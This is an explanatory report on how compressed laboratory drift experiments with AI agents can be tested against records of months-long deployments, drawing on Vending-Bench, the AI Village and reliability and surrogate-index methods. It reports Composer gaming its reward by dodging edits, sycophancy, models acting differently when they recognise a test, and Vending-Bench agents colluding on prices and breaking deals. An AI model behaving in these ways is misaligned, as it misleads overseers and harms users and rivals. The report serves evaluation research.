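# Checking compressed drift experiments against long-running real AI agent deployments

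## What compressed drift experiments are and why they need checking

A compressed drift experiment is a laboratory run, lasting hours or days, that researchers use to see how an AI agent's behaviour might change over months of real use. Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour, goals or values that arises during use and that its operators did not intend. Interest in drift has grown because agents now work for months at a stretch, keeping notes or being retrained as they go, while most tests of them end the same day. A short run may not show what a long one would, so researchers have to compare laboratory results with the logs of agents that ran for months.

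The startup Andon Labs put four AI models in charge of a radio station each for six months, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. Every model got the same starting prompt, a budget of $20 and control over songs, programming, money and contact with listeners, and each had to find its own sponsors. A laboratory that wanted to predict within a week how one of these DJs would sound in the sixth month could have given the same model invented listeners and a sped-up calendar, then read the broadcasts dated six months ahead. The simulated DJ might have stayed steady while the real one became strange, or the reverse, because its listeners were made up and the news the real DJ would talk about had not happened yet.

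The obvious alternative is to let the test run longer. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations give agents a clean task and score them within hours, whereas real deployments last weeks or months, which gives small biases time to compound. The paper's simulated town of agents ran in real time for 15 days. That avoids compression but covers only about a twelfth of the radio stations' run, and even 15 days is too long for a developer who wants to release a model next week.

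### What an agent is made of

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model alone keeps no memory between calls and stops after answering one prompt. Scaffolding is everything that turns the model into an agent: the prompts, the tools, the memory system and the software that calls the model repeatedly. Some engineers use "harness" only for the part that runs this loop, while others use it to mean the same as "scaffolding". The broad sense of scaffolding is more useful for studying drift, because the same model can behave very differently with other prompts, tools or memories. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

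In the AI Village, a public project, more than 15 agents share a group chat and pursue goals on their own computers. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, an agent's prompt contains the operators' description of the situation and the available tools, the agent's own memory, and the latest chat messages and actions. The model then calls a tool, for example to click at certain coordinates. A server carries out the click, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt.

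The memory is plain text written by the agent. After every 40 actions, the scaffolding prompts the agent to note down whatever it wants to keep, adds the note to the end of the memory and starts a new session. Once the memory exceeds a certain length, the agent has to rewrite it to be shorter. Anything it leaves out is missing from every later prompt, unless the agent comes across it again through another agent or an old project. Binksmith writes that agents sometimes forget they have a Twitter account and never tweet again.

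### Change through memory and change through training

In the Twitter example, the agent's behaviour changed because its notes changed, while the model stayed the same. This is memory-driven change, which comes from what accumulates in the agent's context (the text in front of the model at a given moment) or in a store that outlasts the session. Training-driven change comes from changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* makes much the same distinction, but it treats learning within one session and learning through an external store as separate levels.

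*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of memory-driven drift. A user says "I like mild spicy food". A later summary says that the user likes spicy food, a summary of that summary says that the user loves very spicy food, and eventually the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. Each rewrite changes the meaning only slightly. The same process can affect an agent's working habits, when it records a clumsy workaround as the normal way to do a job, and its goals, when accumulated interactions pull it away from its original instructions.

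They also propose a measure:

$$\delta = 1 - \text{sim}(E(M_T), E(K))$$

$M_T$ is the memory after $T$ updates, and $K$ is the true account, for which an unaltered log of the original observations can stand in. $E$ turns each text into a vector, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The measure applies only to the notes, not to what the agent does with them. For example, "mild" and "very" might have similar vectors but lead the agent to choose quite different dinners.

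If every rewrite of the notes adds at most an error of ε and nothing corrects it, the expected total after $T$ rewrites can grow to $T$ × ε. Checking the notes against the log every $N$ rewrites holds it to roughly $N$ × ε. Lam and colleagues derive this from assumptions, not measurements. If drift does build up per rewrite, a compressed experiment needs to match a deployment's number of rewrites but not its calendar time.

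Training-driven change is rarer, since most agents run on weights that their developers fix at deployment and seldom update. *Learning on the Job (2026)* lists the reasons: the training infrastructure costs money, new training can erase old skills, and each update needs a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks. Some developers still retrain deployed models. Cursor, for example, retrains its coding model Composer on the reactions of the programmers who use it, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each round, which takes about five hours, the team deploys a version, converts users' responses into a reward (a score that training pushes the model to raise), adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and releases the result.

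Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to code. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing fell, and the team changed the reward to stop the decline. The change in behavior counts as drift because Cursor did not intend it when it chose to retrain the model.

Changes to an agent's notes and changes to its weights call for different experiments. Notes can differ from one user's agent to the next, and an operator can read, copy or delete them. New weights reach everyone who gets the new version, and their effects are hard to find by inspection. A study of memory therefore needs a realistic history for one agent, while a study of retraining needs a realistic reward, which usually means realistic reactions from many people. Some mechanisms involve both kinds of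 change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that an agent's goals may shift when it reasons about and revises them, and that goals may spread from one copy of a model to another through shared memory banks or through training during use.

### Telling drift from what operators do

A long-running agent rarely stays in one configuration. The Decoder reports that the radio station that began with Claude Haiku 4.5 has run on Opus 4.7 since April, that another moved to Grok 4.3 in May, and that Andon Labs later put the stations on different agent software. In the AI Village, the operators usually set a new goal on Mondays, and any viewer could write in the agents' chat until the operators closed it in August 2025. A shift in behaviour after any of these changes may have nothing to do with drift. A study has to treat each new model, prompt or tool as an intervention,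 record its date, and either model its effect or leave out the period it affects.

Undated interventions cause the most trouble. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) examined how rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT changed within the lifetime of a single model in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They warned that updates to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) confounded the comparison. They work at OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, so outsiders are likely to know less about when a prompt changed.

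Definitions of drift differ on whether changes caused by retraining count. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) restricts the term to behaviour that moves away from its specification "without explicit parameter changes", which would exclude Composer's clarifying questions. The wider definition fits better where developers retrain during use, because the same retraining produces both the wanted and the unwanted change.

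Some lasting changes in memory are appropriate. An assistant should behave differently after its user moves house, for example. Lam and colleagues consider how to distinguish such updates from drift an open problem. Telling them apart requires some evidence of what the user and the operator wanted, which a log of the agent's behaviour alone may not contain.

### How a laboratory shortens the time

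The simplest way to shorten a drift experiment is to skip the hours when nothing happens. Agents in the AI Village work four hours each weekday, or 20 hours a week. Six months of their activity would take 520 hours, or about 22 days, if run without a break. This is about eight times faster, but fitting six months into a week would also require speeding up the working hours, much of which agents can spend waiting for people.

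*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) removes both kinds of waiting. Its agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and a separate tool skips to the next morning. When the agent emails a wholesaler, a language model writes the reply using real information about that company. A formula calculates what customers buy from the price, weekday, season and weather, with some random noise. Most runs take five to ten real hours, and the longest covered 222 simulated days. Runs stop after 2,000 messages, so two complete runs can cover quite different numbers of simulated days.

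Laboratories can speed up retraining as well. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that works through a set of tasks counted as one day. A training step then updates its weights from that day's attempts before the next day's tasks begin. The rule is $\theta_{d+1} = U(\theta_d, H_d; B_d)$, where $\theta_d$ is the weights on day $d$, $H_d$ is the record of that day's work, and $B_d$ is the computing budget for that night's update. The test covers four such days. Liu, He and colleagues built the loop to improve assistants, not to look for drift, but it would work for both.

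Each of these shortcuts can alter the drift being studied. Even removing idle time, which looks like the safest shortcut, can do so, because some memory systems give a note less weight the longer it goes unused. One such rule sets the weight at $\exp(-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^\kappa)$, where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the last use and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set the speed and shape of the fading. With $\eta$ at 30 days and $\kappa$ at 1, a note keeps about 14 per cent of its weight after 60 idle days. If an experiment compresses those 60 days into two without advancing the memory system's clock, the note keeps about 94 per cent, and the agent continues to act on notes that the real one would have largely forgotten.

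Simulated people are a larger worry. Cursor's engineers, who train models on both simulated coding environments and real use, find the computer much easier to simulate than its user, and Jackson and colleagues say that modelling users unavoidably introduces error. The error may stay small in a vending machine business, where customers mostly decide whether to buy. It could be far worse for a companion app, which depends on the user's relationship with the agent, since a real user may lose interest over time. An agent may also realise that its customers are simulated. This evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure.

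The remaining part is the time mapping, the rule for how much real time one unit of the run represents. Rath simulated workflows for windows said to be equivalent to 3 to 18 months, with a median of 127 interactions per workflow. Even over the shortest window, that median is only about 1.4 interactions a day. A quiet back-office process might be that slow, but an agent in the AI Village takes dozens of actions in an afternoon. A claim about "six months" of drift therefore means little without a count of how much a real agent does in six months.

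### Records, and ways to compare against them

The count has to come from a deployment record, which is a dated log of what a real agent did, remembered and was told over weeks or months. Four kinds of deployment produce such logs.

- Agents that run a business, such as the radio stations or Andon Labs' shop and café, leave accounts and messages to and from outsiders.
- Multi-agent villages leave the shared history of many agents that read and answer one another, and the AI Village has opened more than a year of it to researchers.
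- Assistants with persistent memory leave a trail of stored facts and decisions across sessions with the same user; *Springdrift (2026)*, for example, describes one that ran for 23 days with logs detailed enough to reconstruct its decisions afterwards.
- Companion apps leave long personal conversations, in which, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents (2026)* puts it, "interpersonal bonds deepen" while the agent keeps revising its picture of the user.

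In a forecast test, researchers fix the laboratory's prediction before they see the real outcome. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's model GPT-5.4. They predicted how often it would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, and fixed those numbers before inspecting the production data held back for the check. The pipeline that produced the numbers included a change made after the model's release, so the predictions were made without seeing the outcome, but not strictly before it. Their analyses of earlier models were hindcasts, which try to reproduce a change already known to have happened, using only the conditions that preceded it. Another hindcast would be to retrain a model in the laboratory to see whether it becomes sycophantic (pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests), as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update.

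Hindcasts take less work because the record already exists. But a researcher who knows the outcome can more easily fool themselves, since they can keep adjusting the simulated users until the simulation reproduces it. Either kind of test needs a scoring rule chosen beforehand and a no-change baseline, which predicts that the agent will keep behaving as it did. Many behaviours stay the same for months, and correctly predicting no change in them isn't enough to justify a laboratory run, because the baseline makes the same prediction.

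Researchers can also use real histories in the experiment itself. In a replay, they feed recorded real inputs to a model and observe its new responses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how to do this for chat by removing the old model's answer from a recent conversation and having the new model write one in its place. The user's messages up to that point are real, so no simulated user is needed to produce them. But the record contains no reaction to the new answer, because the real user never saw it.

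A fork is a copy of a real agent, with its accumulated history, that researchers continue in simulation from a chosen moment. Liu and colleagues use a small-scale version to repair failed tasks. They reset the environment, repeat the agent's actions up to its first mistake, replace that step and let the agent continue on its own. To study drift, a laboratory could copy a Village agent's memory as it stood on 1 March, run the copy through eight simulated weeks and compare its behaviour with the original's in March and April. Several copies made at the same moment would also drift apart by chance. If they end up far apart, a single copy's failure to match the original is only weak evidence against the method.

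## Theory: what a match between laboratory and record would show

Since copies of one agent can drift apart by chance, we can't expect a compressed run to reproduce a deployment reply for reply. It might still reproduce broader patterns, such as whether a behaviour appears, how common it becomes or what triggers it. A researcher who reports that a simulation "matched" a real agent could mean any of these.

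### Levels of agreement

From weakest to strongest, a compressed run and a deployment record can agree on:

1. **Occurrence.** The behaviour appears in both.
2. **Direction.** It becomes more common in both, or less common in both.
3. **Rate.** It reaches about the same frequency in both.
4. **Time course.** It follows the same curve in both, once the time mapping has converted laboratory time into real time.
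5. **Cause.** Removing the suspected cause stops it in both.

It is easy to find the same behaviour in both the laboratory and the deployment record. Most language models flatter someone occasionally, so a laboratory that generates enough replies will find some flattery in almost any of them. The finding is still useful as a warning of what to look for in the logs. Even if a behaviour doesn't appear in 1,000 independent replies, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000.

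A forecast of which way a behaviour will drift is right half the time by luck, so showing skill requires forecasts for many behaviours. If ten behaviours drifted independently, guessing would get at least nine right only about 1 per cent of the time. Some behaviours, such as flattery and excessive agreement, probably don't drift independently.

Even equal rates can have different causes. An agent might flatter people in the laboratory because simulated users reward it, and in deployment because its operator rewrote the system prompt to make the agent warmer. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to remove the suspected one. In a laboratory they can run the agent again without it, but in a deployment someone has to change the live agent. Cursor came close to this when it changed Composer's reward to stop the fall in editing. A laboratory version would have to show the fall under the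 old reward but not under the new one.

A simulation can also identify the cause of drift correctly while getting the rate wrong by a factor of ten. An operator could still use that result to decide whether to switch off a memory feature, but not to decide how many people to hire to review complaints.

### Scoring a forecast

Williams and colleagues used three measures that would also suit drift. Directional accuracy is the share of behaviours for which the forecast gets the direction of change right. Symmetric multiplicative error compares a forecast rate $p$ with a real rate $q$:

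$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{p}{q}, \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

It equals 1 for a perfect forecast and treats doubling and halving as equally bad. The third measure is a log score, which depends on how probable the forecast made the actual outcome. If $K$ of $N$ real replies show the behaviour, the loss is

$$L(p) = -\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

and lower is better. On average, forecasters get the lowest loss by stating the rate they really expect, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

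Suppose an assistant starts out giving 5 sycophantic replies per 1,000. A compressed run forecasts 6 per 1,000 after three months, but the real rate is 15.

| Forecast | Rate per 1,000 | Multiplicative error | Log loss over 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 3.0 | 84.4 |
| Compressed run | 6 | 2.5 | 82.7 |
| Perfect | 15 | 1.0 | 77.9 |

The compressed run gets the direction right and beats the no-change baseline on both other measures. The 1.7 difference in log loss means the outcome was nearly six times as probable under its forecast as under no change. But it predicted an increase of only one sycophantic reply per 1,000, and the actual increase was ten. Any forecast between 5 and 45 per 1,000 would have had a smaller multiplicative error than no change, so beating the baseline on one behaviour is easy.

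The laboratory also needs enough data to distinguish 6 in 1,000 replies from 5 in 1,000. It would need about 86,000 independent replies at each rate to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 1,000 replies, the forecast rise could easily be noise.

Predicting the direction of a change means little when the real rate hardly moves, so Williams and colleagues also report accuracy for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is reasonable for scoring, but a developer reading the forecasts before release can't know which behaviours will fall in that group.

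Rare behaviours cause a different problem, because a count of zero makes the multiplicative error infinite. The same paper avoids this by estimating each rate as $(K+\tfrac{1}{2})/(N+1)$. A laboratory that sees no cases in 1,000 replies then forecasts about 0.5 per 1,000. If the real rate is 1 per 100,000, the forecast is about 50 times too high, and all of that error comes from the small sample.

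The log score, by contrast, is barely affected by forecast errors on rare behaviours. If the forecast is 1 per million and the real rate is 20 per million, the multiplicative error is 20, but the loss over 1,000 replies is only about 0.04 above the minimum. The sycophancy forecast was off by only 2.5 times but lost 4.8. A study that cares about rare, serious behaviour should therefore report both the multiplicative error and the log score for each behaviour. Averages can hide differences between behaviours. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had a lower log loss than the no-change baseline on 11 of 20 behaviours, but not on average.

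### The time mapping

Any claim about the time course depends on the time mapping. Let $p(s)$ be the rate in the compressed run after $s$ interactions, and $q(t)$ the rate in the deployment after $t$ months. If both rise steadily from the same starting point and the compressed run climbs at least as high, a researcher can always choose the mapping

$$s = g(t) = p^{-1}(q(t))$$

which makes the two curves identical. The perfect fit is evidence only that both rose.

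For example, suppose a compressed run starts at 5 sycophantic replies per 1,000 and gains 1 for every 100 interactions. The real assistant also starts at 5, and reaches 7, 11 and 15 after one, two and three months. If the researcher counts the first month as 200 interactions and the next two as 400 each, the curves coincide, and the researcher can easily explain the difference afterwards by saying that users became busier. Requiring every month to count as the same number of interactions helps, but a researcher who can still choose that number can make any rising straight line fit any other that starts at the same rate.

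The remedy is to set the mapping using an early stretch of the record and then keep it fixed. In the first month the real rate rose from 5 to 7, a rise that took the compressed run 200 interactions. At 200 interactions a month, the forecasts for the second and third months are 9 and 11, while the real rates were 11 and 15. The curves no longer match, and the claim is testable because a mismatch is now possible. After three months the real rate is 1.4 times the forecast. It is 2.1 times the no-change baseline, which should also get the first month's data and therefore predicts 7.

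A straight line through the first two real measurements also gives 9 and 11, so the compressed run, whose own curve was straight, added nothing. Once researchers have fitted the speed to early data, a laboratory run can add information only by predicting a bend in the curve, for example that the rise will level off after the second month. Researchers should therefore use a straight-line extension of the early trend as a second baseline.

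Researchers can also derive the mapping by counting the deployment's messages, memory rewrites or retraining rounds per month. This uses no behavioural data, so the whole curve remains available for the test. They have to choose the unit in advance, because trying several and keeping the best would again let them fit the mapping to the data. One unit may not be enough. If some notes fade with calendar time while summaries degrade with each rewrite, skipping idle hours speeds up the two processes by different factors.

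### When there is only one real run

Most long deployments have happened only once. Each of Andon Labs' radio stations started with a different model, so each is the only run of its kind. Thousands of broadcasts are enough to measure a station's behaviour accurately, but they all belong to one history, in which an early accident may have influenced everything that followed. Retraining has the same problem, because an updated model is the product of one training run, even though millions of people may talk to it.

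Suppose the laboratory repeats its compressed experiment 19 times and measures the rate of sycophancy at the end of each run. If the real run is exchangeable with these, meaning that swapping the labels would leave the probabilities unchanged, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest rate, so the real one has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest. With $n$ compressed runs the chance is $1/(n+1)$, so a study with only four can't get below 1 in 5, however extreme the real agent's rate is. If a surprisingly low rate would also count as a mismatch, the laboratory needs 39 runs to keep the chance of a false mismatch at 1 in 20.

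This test can show that the simulation missed something, but passing it doesn't show that the simulation is accurate. If the 19 runs range from 0 to 60 sycophantic replies per 1,000, a real rate of 15 falls within that range, but so would almost any other rate. A study should therefore report how widely its runs vary. It should also report how many behaviours it checked, because with 20 independent behaviours, the real run has a 64 per cent chance of coming out highest on at least one, even if the simulation is perfect.

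If all 19 compressed runs share the same invented listeners and news, the real run may also stand out simply because the compressed runs resemble one another more than any of them could resemble a real station. More runs with the same listeners won't fix this, but more deployments would help. If a laboratory made 19 runs for each of ten independent deployments and its simulation was sound, the real agent should rank highest or lowest in about one of the ten.

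### Why hindcasts flatter the laboratory

A hindcast tends to make a laboratory look better than it is, even if nobody deliberately tunes the simulation. The researcher has to choose the simulated users, the number of rounds, the grader and the memory settings. Ten such choices with two options each allow 1,024 versions of the experiment, and a researcher who knows the outcome will tend to find the versions that reproduce it more natural.

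OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 illustrate how much such decisions can matter. One test compared the simulation with estimates based on prompts that had caused trouble before. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would give the simulation at least as large an advantage, was 0.13 for the forecasts made before release. It fell to 0.006 after the team improved the pipeline without having seen the outcomes, and rose to 0.047 after the team corrected an error in the prompt-based estimates. Williams and colleagues kept the same hypothesis and scoring rule throughout, and they don't treat the last figure as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results. A team that already knew the outcomes could have stopped at whichever version looked best.

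The models' training data may also include the outcome. A model trained after April 2025, for example, may have been trained on reports of GPT-4o's sycophantic update. If it then plays the agent, the users or the grader in a hindcast, those reports may affect the result, even though the researcher supplied only earlier conditions. The safest remedy is to fill every role with models whose training data end before the event, but this can rule out the newest models, which are the ones developers mostly want to know about. Removing names and dates is less reliable, because a radio station with four rival AI hosts and a $20 budget is easy to recognise. Researchers can also ask a model what happened next and exclude it if it answers correctly, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the event had no influence on its training.

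A fair set of hindcasts needs to include uneventful periods, but people usually hindcast events that became famous because something went wrong. A laboratory procedure that made every model sycophantic would reproduce the April 2025 update and still be wrong about every update that caused no trouble.

### What engineers learned from accelerated life tests

Engineers have compared compressed tests with real use for decades. In an accelerated life test, they run a product at a higher temperature, voltage or rate of use than normal so that it wears out sooner, then estimate how long it would last in ordinary use. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, write that engineers typically justify this extrapolation, "correctly or incorrectly", with physical or empirical models.

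One case in *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability* (Meeker, Escobar and Hong, 2008) was an appliance containing a turbine that could wear out. Eight of ten units failed in the laboratory, while 93 of 4,708 units failed from wear in a field study that tracked them under a two-year warranty.

Ye, Hong and Xie (2013), in *How do heterogeneities in operating environments affect field failure predictions*, reanalysed this case. A standard failure curve, the Weibull distribution, fitted the laboratory data well:

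$$F(x) = 1 - \exp\left[-(x/\alpha)^\beta\right]$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of units that have failed by time $x$, $\alpha$ sets the timescale and $\beta$ sets the shape of the curve. The same kind of curve didn't fit the field data, particularly the early failures. Ye and colleagues attribute the mismatch largely to differences in how and where customers used the appliance. They also cite a consumer survey of washer-dryers in which 14 per cent of machines doing one to four loads a week led to a warranty claim, compared with 25 per cent of those doing more than eight.

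Their model gives each unit in the field its own multiplier $Z$ on the laboratory failure rate:

$$h_{\text{field}}(t) = Z \times h_{\text{lab}}(t)$$

The model fits both data sets when $Z$ varies from customer to customer. The fitted $Z$ averages about 0.08, with a standard deviation more than five times as large, so most units faced mild conditions and a few faced very harsh ones. The model requires $\beta$ to be the same in the laboratory and the field. Separate estimates of 1.55 and 2.66 did not differ significantly, but with only eight laboratory failures this is weak evidence that $\beta$ is the same.

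Varied use also changes the shape of the overall curve. Each unit's risk of failure may rise throughout its life while the risk across all surviving units rises and then falls, because the units under the hardest use fail first. Something similar could happen with companion apps. If a few users quickly push their agents towards flattery and the rest hardly do so at all, the rate at which agents become sycophantic will fall over time, even if every remaining agent is becoming more susceptible. A laboratory experiment with one typical simulated user would not reproduce this pattern, however realistic that user was.

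Engineers solved this problem by calibrating laboratory results against field data. Meeker and colleagues link the two for an existing product, then use the link to predict failures of a new product in the same conditions of use. An agent developer could likewise compare compressed runs of the current model with its deployment record, then use the difference to correct the next model's compressed results. The correction would hold only if people used the new model in much the same way.

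Some accelerated tests have badly misled their users. Meeker (2016), in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, describes a battery that AT&T designed in 1972 and, based on an accelerated test, expected to last 70 years. Problems began in 1978, and the company had to replace a large proportion of the hundreds of thousands it had installed. General Electric stopped testing a new refrigerator compressor after a year without failures. The first one in service failed after a year and a half. Nearly all of them would eventually have failed early, and the episode cost more than $450 million.

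A drift study that finds no drift is in a similar position. Even if the simulation is perfect, finding no drift in 19 compressed runs is compatible with drift in up to about 15 per cent of real ones. Applying more stress doesn't always help, since Meeker also warns that too much can cause new kinds of failure. Simulated users who demand flattery in every message might produce behaviour that real users never would.

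### What economists learned from short-term surrogates

Economists and technology companies try to predict long-term effects from early results. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) tested one way to do this on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside County assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the following nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

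The simplest early estimate would have been far too high. Over the first six quarters the effect averaged 11.7 points, because it was large at first and then faded. The surrogate index works in two steps instead:

1. Using 13,725 people from three other places, the researchers estimated how nine-year employment depended on a person's background and their employment, earnings and benefits in the first six quarters.
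2. They used that relationship to predict nine-year employment for everyone in Riverside, and compared the average prediction for the programme's participants with the average for the control group.

Six quarters of data gave an estimate of 6.1 points, close to the true 6.4. Three quarters would have given 4.2. The test was a hindcast, because the long-term Riverside results already existed when the researchers set them aside. The evidence that six quarters were enough also comes from those results.

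The method relies on two main assumptions besides a fair comparison of participants with controls. Surrogacy means that the programme affects the long-term outcome only through the early outcomes in the index. Comparability means that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in both groups of places. Athey and colleagues checked both with the data they had set aside. With six quarters of data, surrogacy held up well, but comparability didn't, because long-term employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than the data from the other places predicted. Without assuming surrogacy, they could only place the effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points, so much of the estimate's precision comes from that assumption.

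The estimate can still be correct when comparability fails, because an equal error for participants and controls cancels out when they are compared. Likewise, a compressed experiment that makes every agent too sycophantic by the same amount would get the absolute rate wrong, but could still correctly show how much a memory feature adds to sycophancy.

The early outcomes in Riverside were real, however, whereas a compressed experiment simulates the early period too. The surrogate index therefore better supports predicting an agent's sixth month from its first real weeks than from a simulation. Estimating the relationship between early and later outcomes would also require records from other long deployments. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results, and drift researchers would need something similar.

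Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tested the approach on a much larger scale, with 1,098 variants of Netflix's recommendation algorithms. They predicted each variant's effect over 63 days from the first 14 and compared the prediction with the measured result. Prediction and measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. Of the variants Netflix would have launched based on the predictions, 79 per cent were winners at 63 days, and those winners were 65 per cent of all the variants that won at 63 days. None of the variants it would have launched was significantly harmful.

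The 95 per cent should be compared with a baseline of about 79 per cent, the share of 63-day results that showed no significant effect, because always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often. The paper also reports that 86.5 per cent of the 14-day results were insignificant. If both shares are right, the 14-day and 63-day results must have disagreed on at least 7.5 per cent of variants, so the 95 per cent can only be approximate. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which guarantees some agreement. A drift study can avoid this overlap by comparing its early results only with data collected afterwards.

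Combining early signals may matter more than just having them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index, which combines early signals, were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Decisions that aimed directly at revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the status quo.

These successes come mostly from familiar products and common outcomes. The industry participants in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) warned that the simplest surrogates, which use early values of the long-term measure itself, can do poorly for rare events, new products and radical changes to existing ones. Drift research often deals with these cases. A new model with a new memory system has no close predecessor, and the most worrying behaviour may occur only once in a deployment.

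Early and late effects can point in opposite directions. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises engagement in the short term and lowers retention in the long term. An assistant that learns to flatter might collect more thumbs-up clicks in its first fortnight and lose its users by the sixth month. A compressed run that measured only the clicks would get the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

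## Controlled experiments: what compressed runs have found

In the first Vending-Bench experiment, the stronger agents ran their simulated vending machine for two or three months and then stopped selling. Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500, charged it $2 a day, and ended the run early if it failed to pay for ten days in a row. The agent ordered stock by email and sent instructions to a second agent, which stood in for a human worker and filled the machine. The first agent's prompt held only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but it could write notes and look them up later.

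Each model ran five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with the highest average, $2,218 in cash and unsold stock, while a person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 simulated days on average, with almost a fifth of the run left, and in one run it sold nothing.

### Why the early agents broke down

The trouble usually began when the agent sent its worker to fill the machine on the morning of the arrival date given in a wholesaler's email, hours before the goods came. A person would have tried again later. Sonnet, in its shortest run, announced that the business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and cut its legal deadlines from 30 days to one second. In one run, o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of calling them for about 1,300 messages.

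Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on an old delivery email and started selling again. Drift has to last, so breakdowns like this one don't count as drift.

Backlund and Petersson considered whether growing prompts made the models stop selling, since models often do worse with longer inputs. For nine models, they compared the day the 30,000-token memory filled up with the day sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that longer input couldn't be the whole explanation. But that figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 on average and filled its memory on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81.

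Even 0.81 wouldn't prove that full prompts cause breakdowns, because an agent that sends few messages per simulated day will reach both the full prompt and the breakdown late. Sonnet's runs are evidence against the idea, because it kept selling for about 51 days after its memory filled. But GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

The cause of the breakdowns affects how simulated time should be mapped to real time. Researchers should count tokens if full prompts cause the breakdowns, but deliveries if the agent breaks down after misreading them. A real shop might trade for months before it received as many deliveries as the simulated shop did in a few hours.

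Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers can now cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, so the most striking result of 2025, that agents break down after a few simulated months, no longer holds for them. Both the models and their tools changed, so it is unclear which caused the improvement.

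The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Grok 4.7 made $10,537, and Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores.

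These balances are a poor measure of drift, because an agent that bargains badly from the first day can finish with the same balance as one that trades well until October and then stops. The daily record of sales and tool use is more informative, and collecting more of it is becoming affordable. A simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, so the 19 repeats needed for the ranking test described earlier would cost about $2,000 with Sol or $15,400 with Astra.

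Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, came only 12th. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the model recognised the test, recalled the published formula for customer demand and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. Such evaluation awareness can affect honesty as well as profit. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that the same model's rate of cheating on one task fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

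### Cartels and lies

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 used pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

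Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. In four games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. A split like this would rarely occur by chance, but the rival agents had also changed, which may explain some of the difference. A shop owner who had forecast price-fixing from Opus 5's behavior would have needed a new forecast after upgrading to Opus 5.5.

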